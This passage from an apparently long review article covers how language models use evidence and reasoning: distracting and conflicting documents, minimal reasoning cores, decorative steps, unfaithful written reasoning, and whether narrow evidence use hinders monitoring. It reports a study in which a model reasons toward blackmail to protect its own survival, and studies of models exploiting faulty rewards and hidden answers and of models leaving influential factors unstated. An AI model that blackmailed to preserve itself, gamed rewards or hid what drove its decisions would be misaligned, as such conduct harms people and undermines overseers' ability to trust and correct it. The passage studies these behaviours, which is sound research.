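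Training on varied evidence was important. Li and colleagues trained another copy of one model for the same number of steps, but only on questions with complete evidence. On the multi-hop questions, changes in this copy's confidence had a correlation of 0.53 with changes in its success rate, compared with 0.67 for the copy trained on varied evidence. The copy trained only on complete evidence also did worse on both sets of medical cases.

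One of those cases was a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray can show that the bowel is blocked, but only a biopsy confirms the cause.

| Evidence shown to the model | Success rate | Raw confidence | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and physical examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
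| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The raw confidence is almost the same for a guess as for a confirmed diagnosis. The trained confidence does differ between the two, but it is still far too high when the model has only the history.

The raw confidence of the 9-billion-parameter model in this example was too high on all three datasets, but that of the two largest models was too low on all three. The training also transferred poorly. Li and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model on each set of medical cases and tested it on the other. Its confidence ranked the cases better than before, but in one of the two tests its overall error was larger than before training. All the models answered without written reasoning, so the figures may differ for models that reason first.

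### Traces left by the editing

Tests of this kind depend on how researchers make the evidence incomplete. Deleting a passage can leave a clue that it is missing, because the remaining text has less in common with the question. In one collection, Han and colleagues trained a simple classifier on surface features such as length and shared words. When one needed passage was missing, the classifier scored the complete version higher in 92% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

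They therefore broke the chain by changing a name. Suppose one passage names Maria as the director's mother and another gives the date of Maria's death. If "Maria" is changed to "Clara" in the second passage, the documents no longer show when the director's mother died. The simple classifier's score fell to 57%. A language model can still detect that "Clara" is an odd name in that passage without comparing it with the passage about the director.

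*ChainCheck* measures this with a third version, in which the editor changes "Maria" to "Clara" in both passages. This changes the text but keeps the chain intact. A system that responds only to the chain should always rate this version above the broken one and show no preference between it and the original. The table gives results for four systems on 2,276 HotpotQA questions, as percentages of pairs.

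| System | Original rated above broken | Edited but intact rated above broken | Original rated above edited but intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect detector of broken chains | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Simple classifier on Qwen3.8-27B's activations | 99.5 | 69 | 93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned for the task | 99.8 | 96 | 97 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without special training | 96.9 | 82 | 80 |
| Gemma-4-31B, without special training | 85.9 | 82 | 55 |

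Gemma is the only one of the four that shows almost no preference between the original and the harmlessly edited version, but an ordinary benchmark would rank it last because it would compare only the original with the broken version. The simple classifier scores almost perfectly on that ordinary test, yet it usually gives an edited text a lower score even when the chain is intact.

Han and colleagues also built a scorer that cannot follow a chain, because it uses a language model to measure how probable the wording of each passage is, one passage at a time. On 2,214 of the questions, it rated the original above the broken version 99.7% of the time, matching the best systems they tested. A system can therefore get a near-perfect score entirely from traces of the editing.

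The systems respond to more than these traces. The intact version has two edited passages and the broken one has only one, which puts a system that penalizes edits at a disadvantage. In a further test, Han and colleagues used two replacement names and arranged the passages so that each edited passage appeared equally often in intact and broken chains. The scorer that reads one passage at a time then did no better than chance, while all 11 systems preferred the intact chains in 81–98% of pairs. But a program that only checked whether the two names matched scored 100%. The systems evidently detect mismatched names, which is only a small part of understanding a chain.

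The pattern also varied between datasets. On a second dataset, the systems trained on edited text responded strongly to the chain as well as to the edits, and Han and colleagues do not know why. On two datasets, one untrained model met their criterion for responding more to the chain than to the edits, but it failed on HotpotQA, where they had the most independent questions.

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) similarly argues that in fact-checking, the way researchers construct examples of insufficient evidence limits what a good score can show. This concern also applies to Li and colleagues' trained model. They kept the number of passages constant and compared versions that lacked different passages, which rules out some clues. But the model could still have learned to recognize passages that look as if they contain an answer, without checking that the chain leads to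 them.

### When extra text makes answers worse

If unneeded text distracts models, giving them less text may help. Perez and colleagues tested this on a question-answering model, using multiple-choice reading exams. For each answer option, a separate program chose the sentences that would most persuade the model to pick that option. The model then answered from the chosen sentences instead of the whole passage.

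A model trained on passages of about 10 sentences and tested on passages of about 30 got 44.1% right with the full text and up to 50.2% with selected sentences. Randomly chosen sentences gave 44.7%, so the benefit came from the selection and not from the shorter text. On short passages like those in training, selection made almost no difference (57.7% at best, against 57.4% without it). A model trained on passages of all lengths reached 60.0% on the long ones with the full text. Selection therefore made up for some of the missing training on long passages, but the full text was still useful.

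The method also selects the strongest evidence for every option. Selecting evidence for only one option is riskier, since people picked a given wrong option about 16% of the time when they saw no text, but about 31% of the time when they saw one sentence chosen to support it. People who saw the sentences for all the options got up to 73% of questions right after reading about a fifth of the passage, compared with 82% with the whole passage.

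Newer models can read far longer documents, but irrelevant text still affects them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a test in which a model was given four worked examples with helpful documents, then a factual question with documents that did not contain the answer. Its score was 30–40% lower, in relative terms, than when it was given no documents. The worked examples may have led it to look for an answer in the text. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%.

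The kind of extra text seems to matter more than the amount. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), the damage from irrelevant text stopped growing after about 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and it was similar whether the text came before the question, after it or in the middle. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that models that reason before answering were less accurate when a distracting text resembled the question. They also wrote longer reasoning then, apparently because they treated the text as useful information. Making the distracting text longer did not have that effect.

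*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that removing misleading documents from a long input helped substantially only when almost none remained. Accuracy fell sharply with the first few misleading documents, then levelled off as their share increased. Most of the benefit of ordinary filtering came from shortening the input.

These results support ignoring irrelevant text, which is compatible with using all the relevant evidence. But a model has to read a passage to find out whether it is relevant. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to find a number in a text with 50 distracting sentences. It was always right when those sentences were clearly different from the one it needed. When one distracting sentence had identical wording but a different number, accuracy fell to 67%, and with two it fell to 33%. If the sentences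 differ only in the number, guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first case and 33% in the second. The text would then contradict itself, and the best response would be to point that out.

### Evidence against a supported answer

Contradictory evidence is the best test of whether a model uses everything in its documents. A model that stops once it has enough support for an answer can do well on questions where all the evidence agrees, but it will miss a later passage that undermines the answer.

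Older models often failed to use all the evidence even within a single sentence. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai et al., 2023) applied a model trained to judge the sentiment of tweets to product reviews. Many neutral reviews combined praise with criticism, such as a complaint about the wrapping of a product that worked well. The model seemed to follow one emotional word and ignore words that pointed the other way. It labeled 97.5% of reviews containing "worst" as negative, and its F1 score on them was 25 points lower than on reviews in general.

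More recent models still overlook contradictions in longer texts. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two conflicting facts in one text and asked models for a person's name. In texts of about 1,000 words, the models almost always gave one name without mentioning the other. In texts of about 25,000 words, some models more often found neither name. The prompt told the models to answer with only the name, which discouraged comment. Without that instruction, they reported more contradictions but still missed a large majority.

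A document can also contradict what a model learned in training. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), every prompt contained such a conflict, but only about a third of the responses mentioned it. Models usually adopted the document's answer, most often without acknowledging the conflict. Models that mentioned it in their explanation were much more likely to keep their original answer. This is a correlation, so it does not show that prompting models to look for conflicts would change their answers.

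The order of the evidence also affects models' conclusions. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models equivalent documents for and against a claim. The models were significantly less likely to change their answers when the confirming documents came first. A model that weighed every document fairly would reach the same conclusion in either order.

Models that search for their own evidence may endorse a false claim because they never open the page that contradicts it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave models outdated claims about sports. When Gemma-4-31B had to find the relevant Wikipedia page in a list of search results, it endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims, and in all 14 cases it had not opened any page. When the page was already in the prompt, it endorsed none. Having the page in the prompt also reduced another model's endorsements from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50, though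 a smaller model still endorsed 8 of 49. The stronger models' errors therefore came mainly from not opening the relevant page.

Other tests also found that models answer too early. According to *DoGBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark found that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the model Nemotron gave a definite answer in 98.6% of responses when the supplied text was neutral and in 99.2% when it contained part of the evidence. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions. Five leading models still chose one of the remaining options in 55–81% of cases. Instructions that emphasized safety reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The same models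 also gave inappropriate answers to an average of 30% of 861 open-ended health questions, which don't encourage a model to choose an option as exam questions do.

Finding the evidence is a large part of the problem. Elbakian and Carton (2025) consider proper use of evidence a key aspect of alignment. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, they asked two commercial models to classify documents and pick out the supporting text. Wrong classifications were strongly associated with failures to pick out the text that human annotators had marked, and these failures were mostly unrelated to failures to interpret that text.

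But a model may open a contradictory source and still give it too little weight. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a wrong hypothesis before they searched a collection with balanced evidence for the wrong and right answers. The hypothesis lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points. One agent still seemed to adopt the hypothesis in 45% of the runs in which it had opened evidence against it. The researchers then told the agents to look for evidence against their leading answer, or to open at least one source for each candidate answer, but opening more contradictory sources did not necessarily make the answers more accurate. When the wrong hypothesis came from the user, the agents may have been deferring to the user rather than overlooking the evidence.

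## How much of its written reasoning does a model's answer need?

Most current language models write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer. Each step becomes part of the input for what the model writes next, so the steps are evidence too, and researchers can run deletion tests on them.

### Minimal cores

In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) define the *minimal core* as the smallest subset of a model's reasoning steps that is sufficient to preserve its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the core contains k of the T steps the model wrote, the removable share of the reasoning is 1 − k/T.

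Ten steps have 1,024 subsets, so Chowdhury and Manocha use greedy backward deletion, which takes at most 55 checks for ten steps. It resembles Carter and colleagues' search for sufficient words in beer reviews. The procedure repeatedly deletes the step whose removal does the least harm, for example to the model's confidence, but only if the answer stays the same. It stops when deleting any remaining step would change the answer. Again, a smaller core may exist.

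They applied the procedure to four models on six benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500, AMC23 and AIME24 (harder mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (expert-level science) and StrategyQA (common-sense questions that need several facts). On average, 46% of the steps were removable, and the shortened reasoning gave the original answer in 86% of cases. The table shows results for the smallest of the four models and for GPT-5, the strongest.

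| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: steps written and kept | Same answer | GPT-5: steps written and kept | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.9 → 4.4 | 90% | 9.8 → 3.8 | 96% |
| StrategyQA | 7.4 → 3.7 | 88% | 8.1 → 3.2 | 95% |
| MATH500 | 12.3 → 7.3 | 84% | 13.7 → 6.5 | 90% |
| AMC23 | 9.8 → 6.0 | 81% | 10.9 → 5.2 | 90% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.8 → 5.0 | 76% | 8.7 → 4.4 | 84% |
| AIME24 | 10.2 → 6.7 | 77% | 11.4 → 6.0 | 85% |

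Chowdhury and Manocha found that the removable share of the reasoning fell from 58% for easy problems to 34% for hard ones. Asking for concise reasoning also lowered it, from 46% to 32%. The concise reasoning had 6.4 steps instead of 9.8, while the core shrank only from about 5.3 steps to 4.4, so most of what the models left out was text that the procedure would have deleted anyway.

Which steps are removed matters as well as how many. When the greedy procedure removed 40% of the steps, the answer stayed the same in 84% of cases, compared with 57% when the same share was removed at random. A model that read another model's core gave the same answer in 85% of cases, compared with 88% when it read the full reasoning and 64% when it read a random selection as short as the core.

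Chowdhury and Manocha measure a step's necessity by deleting it from the full reasoning and recording the increase in loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the original answer's probability. If a deletion halves that probability, the step's necessity is log 2, or about 0.69. On average, the three most necessary steps accounted for 65% of the total necessity. If every step in a ten-step chain mattered equally, three would account for 30%. Three steps are not usually enough for the answer, however, since the average core had about five.

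### Cores that lose the answer

The 86% retention is puzzling because every core should keep its answer. The procedure deletes a step only if the answer stays the same, and Chowdhury and Manocha prove that it must then end with a sufficient subset. Their appendix defines retention as the share of cases in which the shortened reasoning gives the same answer as the full reasoning, which is also the condition for deleting a step. It reports 87% and 88% for the same method in other comparisons and does not explain why retention is below 100%.

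Randomness is one possible cause. If a model's answer varies between runs, it can stay the same by chance when a necessary step is removed, so the step is wrongly counted as removable. A ten-step chain can take up to 55 checks, and this error can occur at any of them. A fresh run on the finished core may then produce a different answer. If answers to hard problems are less stable, this would fit the finding that only 69% of cores kept the answer on those problems. Whatever the cause, some of the steps counted as removable were evidently needed.

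Other cores look too large. In one published example, the problem is to find 2x if x + 5 = 12. The core keeps two of the four steps, evidently those that find x = 7 and conclude 2x = 14. But the last step states the answer, so it should have been enough by itself. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact sizes, but it comes from short, numbered reasoning of about ten steps, while models trained to reason at length can write thousands of tokens.

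### What the original computation used

A minimal core shows what a model can do with edited text, but not what the model used when it first answered. The model may have settled on an answer before writing anything, or it may have relied on a written step that it no longer needs because it can redo a short calculation internally. So Chowdhury and Manocha call their measure behavioural.

If a model calculates the same number twice, the calculations are redundant, like the signs in the any-sign model, and each seems unnecessary when deleted alone. The 65% figure therefore measures only the support that is unique to a single step.

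After a sentence is deleted from its reasoning, a model can restate the same idea as it continues writing. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to protect itself. The researchers removed a sentence, had the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning, and repeated this until the sentence's content no longer reappeared. When they replaced each sentence only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they kept the content out altogether, sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect on the decision, while statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost none. The statements about survival were also the easiest to eliminate, usually within four attempts.

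### Four kinds of removable step

Deletion treats all removable steps alike, but some of them could help catch an error. Another of Chowdhury and Manocha's examples gives two positive numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21, and asks for the sum of their squares. The core squares the sum to get 100 and subtracts twice the product, 42, to get 58. The removed steps include a remark about the form of the problem and a second solution, which finds that the numbers are 3 and 7 and adds 9 to 49. The second solution could reveal a mistake in the first.

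Suppose the model mistakenly subtracted 21 instead of 42 and got 79. The table shows what each kind of removable step could then contribute.

| Kind of step | Example | Effect on the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | "So the squares add up to 79." | Repeats it |
| Independent check | 79 + 42 is 121, but it should be 100 | Reveals it |
| Alternative route | The numbers are 3 and 7, so the answer is 9 + 49 = 58 | Reveals it and supplies the right answer |
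| Text that never influenced the answer | Any of the above, if the model ignores it | None |

*Protective redundancy* is a step that the answer does not need now but that could keep it correct if there were an error elsewhere. Independent checks and alternative routes to the answer can provide this protection, but a restatement usually cannot, although it may keep an important fact nearby in a long chain. A deletion test on correct reasoning does not detect this protection because there is no error to catch.

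The wording of a step helps to identify the first three kinds. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step as a check only if it tries to confirm or refute an earlier result, for example by recalculating it or looking for a counterexample. It puts exploring another strategy in a separate category. The wording doesn't show whether a step influenced the answer, since a sentence that begins "let me verify" may have no effect on it.

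### Testing whether a model uses its checks

Adding an error to a model's written reasoning can show whether the model uses the checks in that reasoning. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in a chain of thought and asked the model to answer from the altered text. In one example, the model followed a correct check and recovered the right answer, but in another it ignored a correct check and gave a wrong answer.

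They score each step by changing its numbers twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too. If D₁ and D₀ are the resulting changes in the model's confidence in its original answer, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|D_1| + |D_0|\big)$$

Suppose that altering a checking step doesn't change the model's confidence in its answer when the earlier steps are correct, but lowers it from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are wrong. The step's score is the average of the two drops, 0 and 0.50, which is 0.25. A test that altered only the checking step and left the earlier steps correct would have given it a score of zero.

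Even so, many steps scored close to zero. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps *decorative*. Most of these steps are intermediate calculations, and some are checks. The score may underrate a calculation that matters only later, because it measures the model's answer immediately after the step, when the model may not yet be able to solve the problem.

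Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy in another model, Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 chains shortened this way. The smaller model's reasoning on new MATH problems fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of a third (they report 66% in their abstract), and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", can also help protect a model's reasoning from disruption. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine reasoning models partway through problems that all of them could solve. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters or unrelated text, then had each model continue. The models usually recovered, especially the larger ones, and expressions of doubt were central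 to their recovery. However, some disturbances more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

When another model paraphrased the reasoning without changing its meaning, expressions of doubt became rarer, the continuations became shorter and accuracy fell. The unfamiliar style may also have lowered accuracy, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of doubt. It still shows that text with no mathematical content can affect whether a model reaches the right answer.

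### When a model skips the step it has written

A model can learn to write a correct-looking step and then ignore it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, reproduced this in small networks trained on arithmetic such as

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

The first expression is the prompt, the second is the written step, and the third is the answer. (Whole numbers wrap around after 96, so −1 becomes 96.) The researchers put a random number into 1% of the prompts and 10% of the written steps, but always kept the original problem's answer. A network that calculates from the written step is therefore right about 90% of the time, and one that calculates from the prompt is right about 99% of the time.

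Early in training, the network calculated the answer from the written step, which takes one operation instead of two. Later, it became uncertain whenever the prompt and the step disagreed. By the end, it calculated the answer from the prompt, and changing the step had little effect. When the prompts contained more errors than the steps, the network kept using the steps.

The prompt and the written step both predict the answer, and the experiment tests which one the network follows when they conflict. With no errors in the data, both predict the answer perfectly, and the network followed the written step because it was simpler. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by reversing the order of the two expressions, and the network still relied on the simpler one. When they made the prompt harder to calculate, it took more errors in the written step before the network began to skip that step.

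Skipping the step made the network more accurate here, since the prompt was the more reliable source, but the written step no longer shows where the answer comes from. In a related result, *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that corrupting 5–20% of the reasoning steps in the training data hardly changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy. The model may have learned the right steps despite the noise, or learned to depend less on the written steps.

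Wang and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts make a network more likely to skip its written steps. They used problems of the form (a − b) × c, with numbers that wrap around after 37, and counted a problem as having a shortcut when c was 0, 2 or 19. On these problems, the network more often reached the right answer after writing a wrong step, and altering the step changed its predictions less. But anything multiplied by 0 is 0, and anything multiplied by 19 is either 0 or 19 here, so even a network that always followed its written step would seem to ignore it on many of these problems. The result is compatible with shortcuts causing skipped steps, but the experiment with unreliable steps is much better evidence of how skipping arises.

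### Answers chosen before the reasoning

If a model has found a shortcut, it may settle on an answer early and use the remaining text to justify it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, looked for this in three models with 3–4 billion parameters. They cut off the reasoning after each step, made the model begin its answer, and measured how concentrated its probabilities for the next token were:

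$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. C is zero if the model is certain of one token and about −0.69 if it is split evenly between two. Computing C does not require the correct answer, because C measures only how certain the model is. Zhang and colleagues then summarized the whole sequence by the area under the curve, which is larger when C rises early.

The experiments used three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the prompt attributed the right answer to a Stanford professor. In the second, the answer was hidden in the prompt during reinforcement learning, for example as the question's index number. In the third, a faulty reward also accepted wrong answers if they were divisible by 5 in mathematics or contained a "2" in programming. A response counted as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or the faulty reward but failed without it.

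Confidence tended to be high early in shortcut responses and to rise more gradually in the others. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, a randomly chosen shortcut response scored higher than a randomly chosen faithful one 78% of the time with the professor's hint, 87% with the hidden answer and 93% with the faulty reward. Guessing would give 50%. For programming, the figures were 64–77%, perhaps because one token reveals less about a long answer. Asking the models how likely their answers were to pass worked badly, since they often reported *less* confidence when they had used a shortcut.

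Early confidence is only a warning sign, because a model that knows the answer to an easy question will also commit to it at once. The mathematics test did not cover this case, since it included only challenging problems. The method also needs labelled examples to decide how early is too early.

Later text can still affect the answer after a model commits to one early. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after a misleading hint from a professor, and transferred its opening sentences to a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they transferred, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The increase was usually gradual. The word "wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, so the hint may have suppressed some of the doubt that helps models recover from errors.

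### Does shorter reasoning make a model less robust?

If some removable text is protective, training a model to write less could make it more fragile. Training it to leave out the reasoning altogether certainly can. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* tested models on GSM8K under a distribution shift after training them with or without written reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.4% before this training, 79.2% after training with reasoning, and 19.4% after training without it. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that *latent reasoning*, in which a model works through a few internal states instead of words, is generally more vulnerable to misleading input than written reasoning, which gives a model more opportunities to reconsider an early error.

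Moderate shortening has less consistent effects, and problem difficulty explains part of the variation. In *ThinkEdit* (2025), accuracy on the hardest MATH problems was about 20% lower when the reasoning was unusually short, though this is only a correlation. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that a simple length penalty suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems and does too little to reduce repetition on easy ones. Its method adjusts the penalty to the difficulty and keeps 75–80% of the original length on hard benchmarks. According to *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), some penalties make accuracy collapse once answers become shorter than a model can manage.

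Other experiments shortened reasoning substantially without this loss of accuracy. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) trained two models to write shorter reasoning on mathematics, then tested them on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Their reasoning was less than half as long, and accuracy rose by about 4 points. *DLER* (2025) attributes earlier losses to poor training techniques and reports cuts of over 70% with no loss of accuracy. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models on incomplete chains of reasoning. This improved their answers from incomplete chains, including on new benchmarks, and made little difference when the reasoning was complete.

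Accuracy scores may miss some of the damage from shortening a model's reasoning. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, also tested whether models with shortened reasoning responded safely to harmful requests and recognized questions that the supplied text could not answer. The second test is closer to comprehensive use because it requires the model to detect missing evidence. The table gives some of their results as percentages.

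| Model | Safe responses | Unanswerable questions recognized | Accuracy in 29 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 75.8 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to be concise | 63.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with L1 | 58.8 | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 21.5 | 51.0 | 26.2 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained with L1 | 20.3 | 34.6 | 25.7 |

L1, a reinforcement-learning method for controlling the length of reasoning, made the smaller model much worse at recognizing unanswerable questions but the larger one slightly better. The larger model also lost 10 points on safety. The instruction to be concise gives a cleaner comparison, because further training can change a model in many ways besides length. That instruction lowered two of the scores and raised the third. Zeng and colleagues' own training method, which took safety into account, raised all three scores for one model, so shortening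 the reasoning does not have to cause these losses.

Most of these studies use harder or different benchmarks, though altered versions of familiar problems would test robustness more directly. *Can Reasoning Path still be Effective as Input?* (2025) describes research on the robustness of shortened reasoning as limited. It tested prompts that were paraphrased or had some characters replaced, and both methods it examined could still shorten the reasoning. Neither change alters the right answer, so the test cannot show whether a model with shortened reasoning would notice a new condition in a familiar problem.

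Length is also a crude target for training. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), rewarding Qwen3-4B for short reasoning initially reduced length without reducing correctness. With more training, the reasoning grew longer again, mainly in wrong answers. Rewarding long reasoning produced more text, but the text became increasingly repetitive. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) found that the order of training mattered. Models stayed robust when they learned to solve a type of problem reliably before they learned to solve it briefly.

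The quality of the checks may be a better target. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to judge whether their own solutions were correct. The trained models needed significantly fewer tokens to solve a problem, and they were better at finding and correcting mistakes that the researchers had planted in partly finished reasoning.

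## Is a model that relies on less evidence harder to oversee?

Checking steps can help a model catch its own mistakes, but the people who build and use it also need ways to catch them. A *monitor* is a person, classifier or second model that checks another model's inputs, reasoning or outputs. Relying on less evidence can make a model harder or easier to monitor, depending on whether the monitor can find out which evidence the model used.

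### The case for "harder"

The argument that narrow use makes oversight harder has three premises:

1. When several cues point to the same answer, a correct answer does not show which of them the model used.
2. Evidence that a model ignores cannot change its answer or lower its confidence, so it cannot warn anyone of a mistake.
3. Testers discover which cue a model uses by changing that cue, so they must first suspect it.

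If all three hold, a model that relies on a shortcut can pass review and give no sign of trouble until conditions change.

However, a correct answer alone does not show how any kind of model reached it. When the hospital's three-cue model labels a cancer correctly, the label is no better proof of medical reasoning than the same label from the ruler model.

The models differ in whether their confidence drops when the medical cues conflict. Suppose each of the three medical cues adds or subtracts 1.5 on a classifier's log-odds scale. If all three indicate cancer, the total is 4.5 and the classifier is 99% confident. If one disagrees, the total falls to 1.5 and the confidence to 82%. A classifier that gets the whole 4.5 from the ruler is 99% confident about every lesion beside a ruler. If the hospital sent all cases below 90% to a dermatologist, the dermatologist would review the lesions with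 conflicting cues under the first classifier, but no lesions beside a ruler under the second. This benefit depends on the weights, though. If each medical cue added or subtracted 5, the first classifier would still be 99% confident when one cue disagreed.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tried to make testers rely less on guesswork. They studied seven language models that screened job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. For each task, another language model read 30 inputs and proposed factors that might affect the decisions. The researchers then added or removed each factor in up to 2,500 inputs and looked for factors that shifted the decisions but that the screening model rarely cited as a reason.

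The search rediscovered effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had found by hand, and also found effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. Where that sentence reversed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In two otherwise identical applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one and acceptable in the other.

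Automation makes it easier to propose candidate factors, but the search still misses any factor that neither a person nor the language model proposes. Each additional candidate also raises the standard of proof. To keep the overall risk of a false discovery at 5%, Arcuschin and colleagues divide that 5% among all the candidates, so each of 50 candidates has to pass a threshold of 0.1%. Detecting small effects then takes many more inputs.

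### The case for "easier"

The opposing argument is that a model that relies on less evidence is easier to oversee, because reviewers have limited time. If a rule uses only one yes-or-no cue, a reviewer can check both cases. If a decision depends on many interacting cues, there may be too many combinations to inspect, and a full explanation may be too long for a reviewer to follow.

This argument assumes that the reviewer already knows which cue the model uses. The same model can be harder to oversee because its cue is difficult to find, and easier to oversee because the cue is simple to judge once found, as with the ruler model. Whether it is harder to oversee overall depends on what reviewers receive, usually a list of reasons, some highlighted passages or a chain of thought.

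### Do models cite the factors that matter most?

In September 2026, researchers at the bank BNY directly tested the reasons that language models list for their answers, in *Necessary or Sufficient?*. In one task, a model read a client profile with 18 fields, such as age and financial goals, and recommended one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky segments from eight categories, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. Each task had 100 synthetic inputs, and for each one the model had to rank the three factors that had influenced it most.

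The researchers then changed one factor at a time and ran the model three times. A factor's necessity score is the share of runs in which the output changed. For the sufficiency score, they kept the factor, hid or removed the other changeable ones, and counted how often the output stayed the same. They scored both cited and uncited factors. The table shows averages over eight models and settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

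| | Recommending an adviser | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a factor's place in the list and its necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation between a factor's place in the list and its sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Responses where some uncited factor was more necessary than the weakest cited one | 58% | 26% |
| Responses where some uncited factor was more sufficient than the weakest cited one | 58% | 9% |

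The lists contain real information. If all 18 client fields had different scores, a model that cited three at random would have a 99.9% chance of leaving out a field that scored higher than at least one it cited. But a reviewer who treated the list as complete would often overlook important evidence. In the adviser task, the most necessary uncited field scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.73 for the field the models cited first and 0.48 for the one they cited third.

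Some of these omissions may be noise, because the comparison uses the highest score among up to 15 uncited factors, each scored from only three runs. Redundancy can also hide a factor's influence, so a low necessity score doesn't prove that a citation was false. A model that uses ten factors also can't report them all in a list of three. Broad use of evidence is therefore harder to report in a short explanation, which gives some support to the view that a model relying on less evidence is easier to oversee.

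More reasoning reduced one kind of omission. As GPT-5.4's reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of adviser recommendations that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76% to 40%. In the risk task, the share fell from 25% to 3%. The order of the cited factors did not improve as steadily.

### When a reviewer needs all the evidence

An incomplete list of evidence can be enough, depending on what the reviewer has to establish. One passage can prove that a contract contains a termination clause. But a reviewer needs every relevant passage to prove that the contract contains no clause of some forbidden kind, or to count the clauses that meet a standard. Compliance reviews and medical billing often involve claims that require every relevant passage, although a quick check that a diagnosis code has some support needs only a sufficient subset.

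In the medical-coding study by Beckh and colleagues, pooling the extracts of ten models captured much more of the relevant text, but the share of extracted words that annotators had also marked fell from 70% to 49%. Training the models on human-marked evidence raised that share to 57% for the pooled extracts, but they didn't capture more of the relevant text. Adding a second model to the pool brought the largest gain, and any four models together found more relevant text than the best single model.

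Pooling added little reading, since the pooled lists averaged about 11 distinct words or word fragments, from notes of about 6,000. Some of the apparent errors were valid evidence that the annotators had overlooked. But pooling still missed some evidence. In one note, the annotators marked the phrase "glomus vagale tumor". Nearly all the models found related fragments elsewhere, but none extracted "tumor", perhaps because the word appears with so many codes that it does little to distinguish them.

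A pooled list of the passages that ten models relied on helps a reviewer decide whether the code is right. It is much less useful for overseeing any one of those models, because it includes passages that the model did not rely on.

### Using little evidence and stating little

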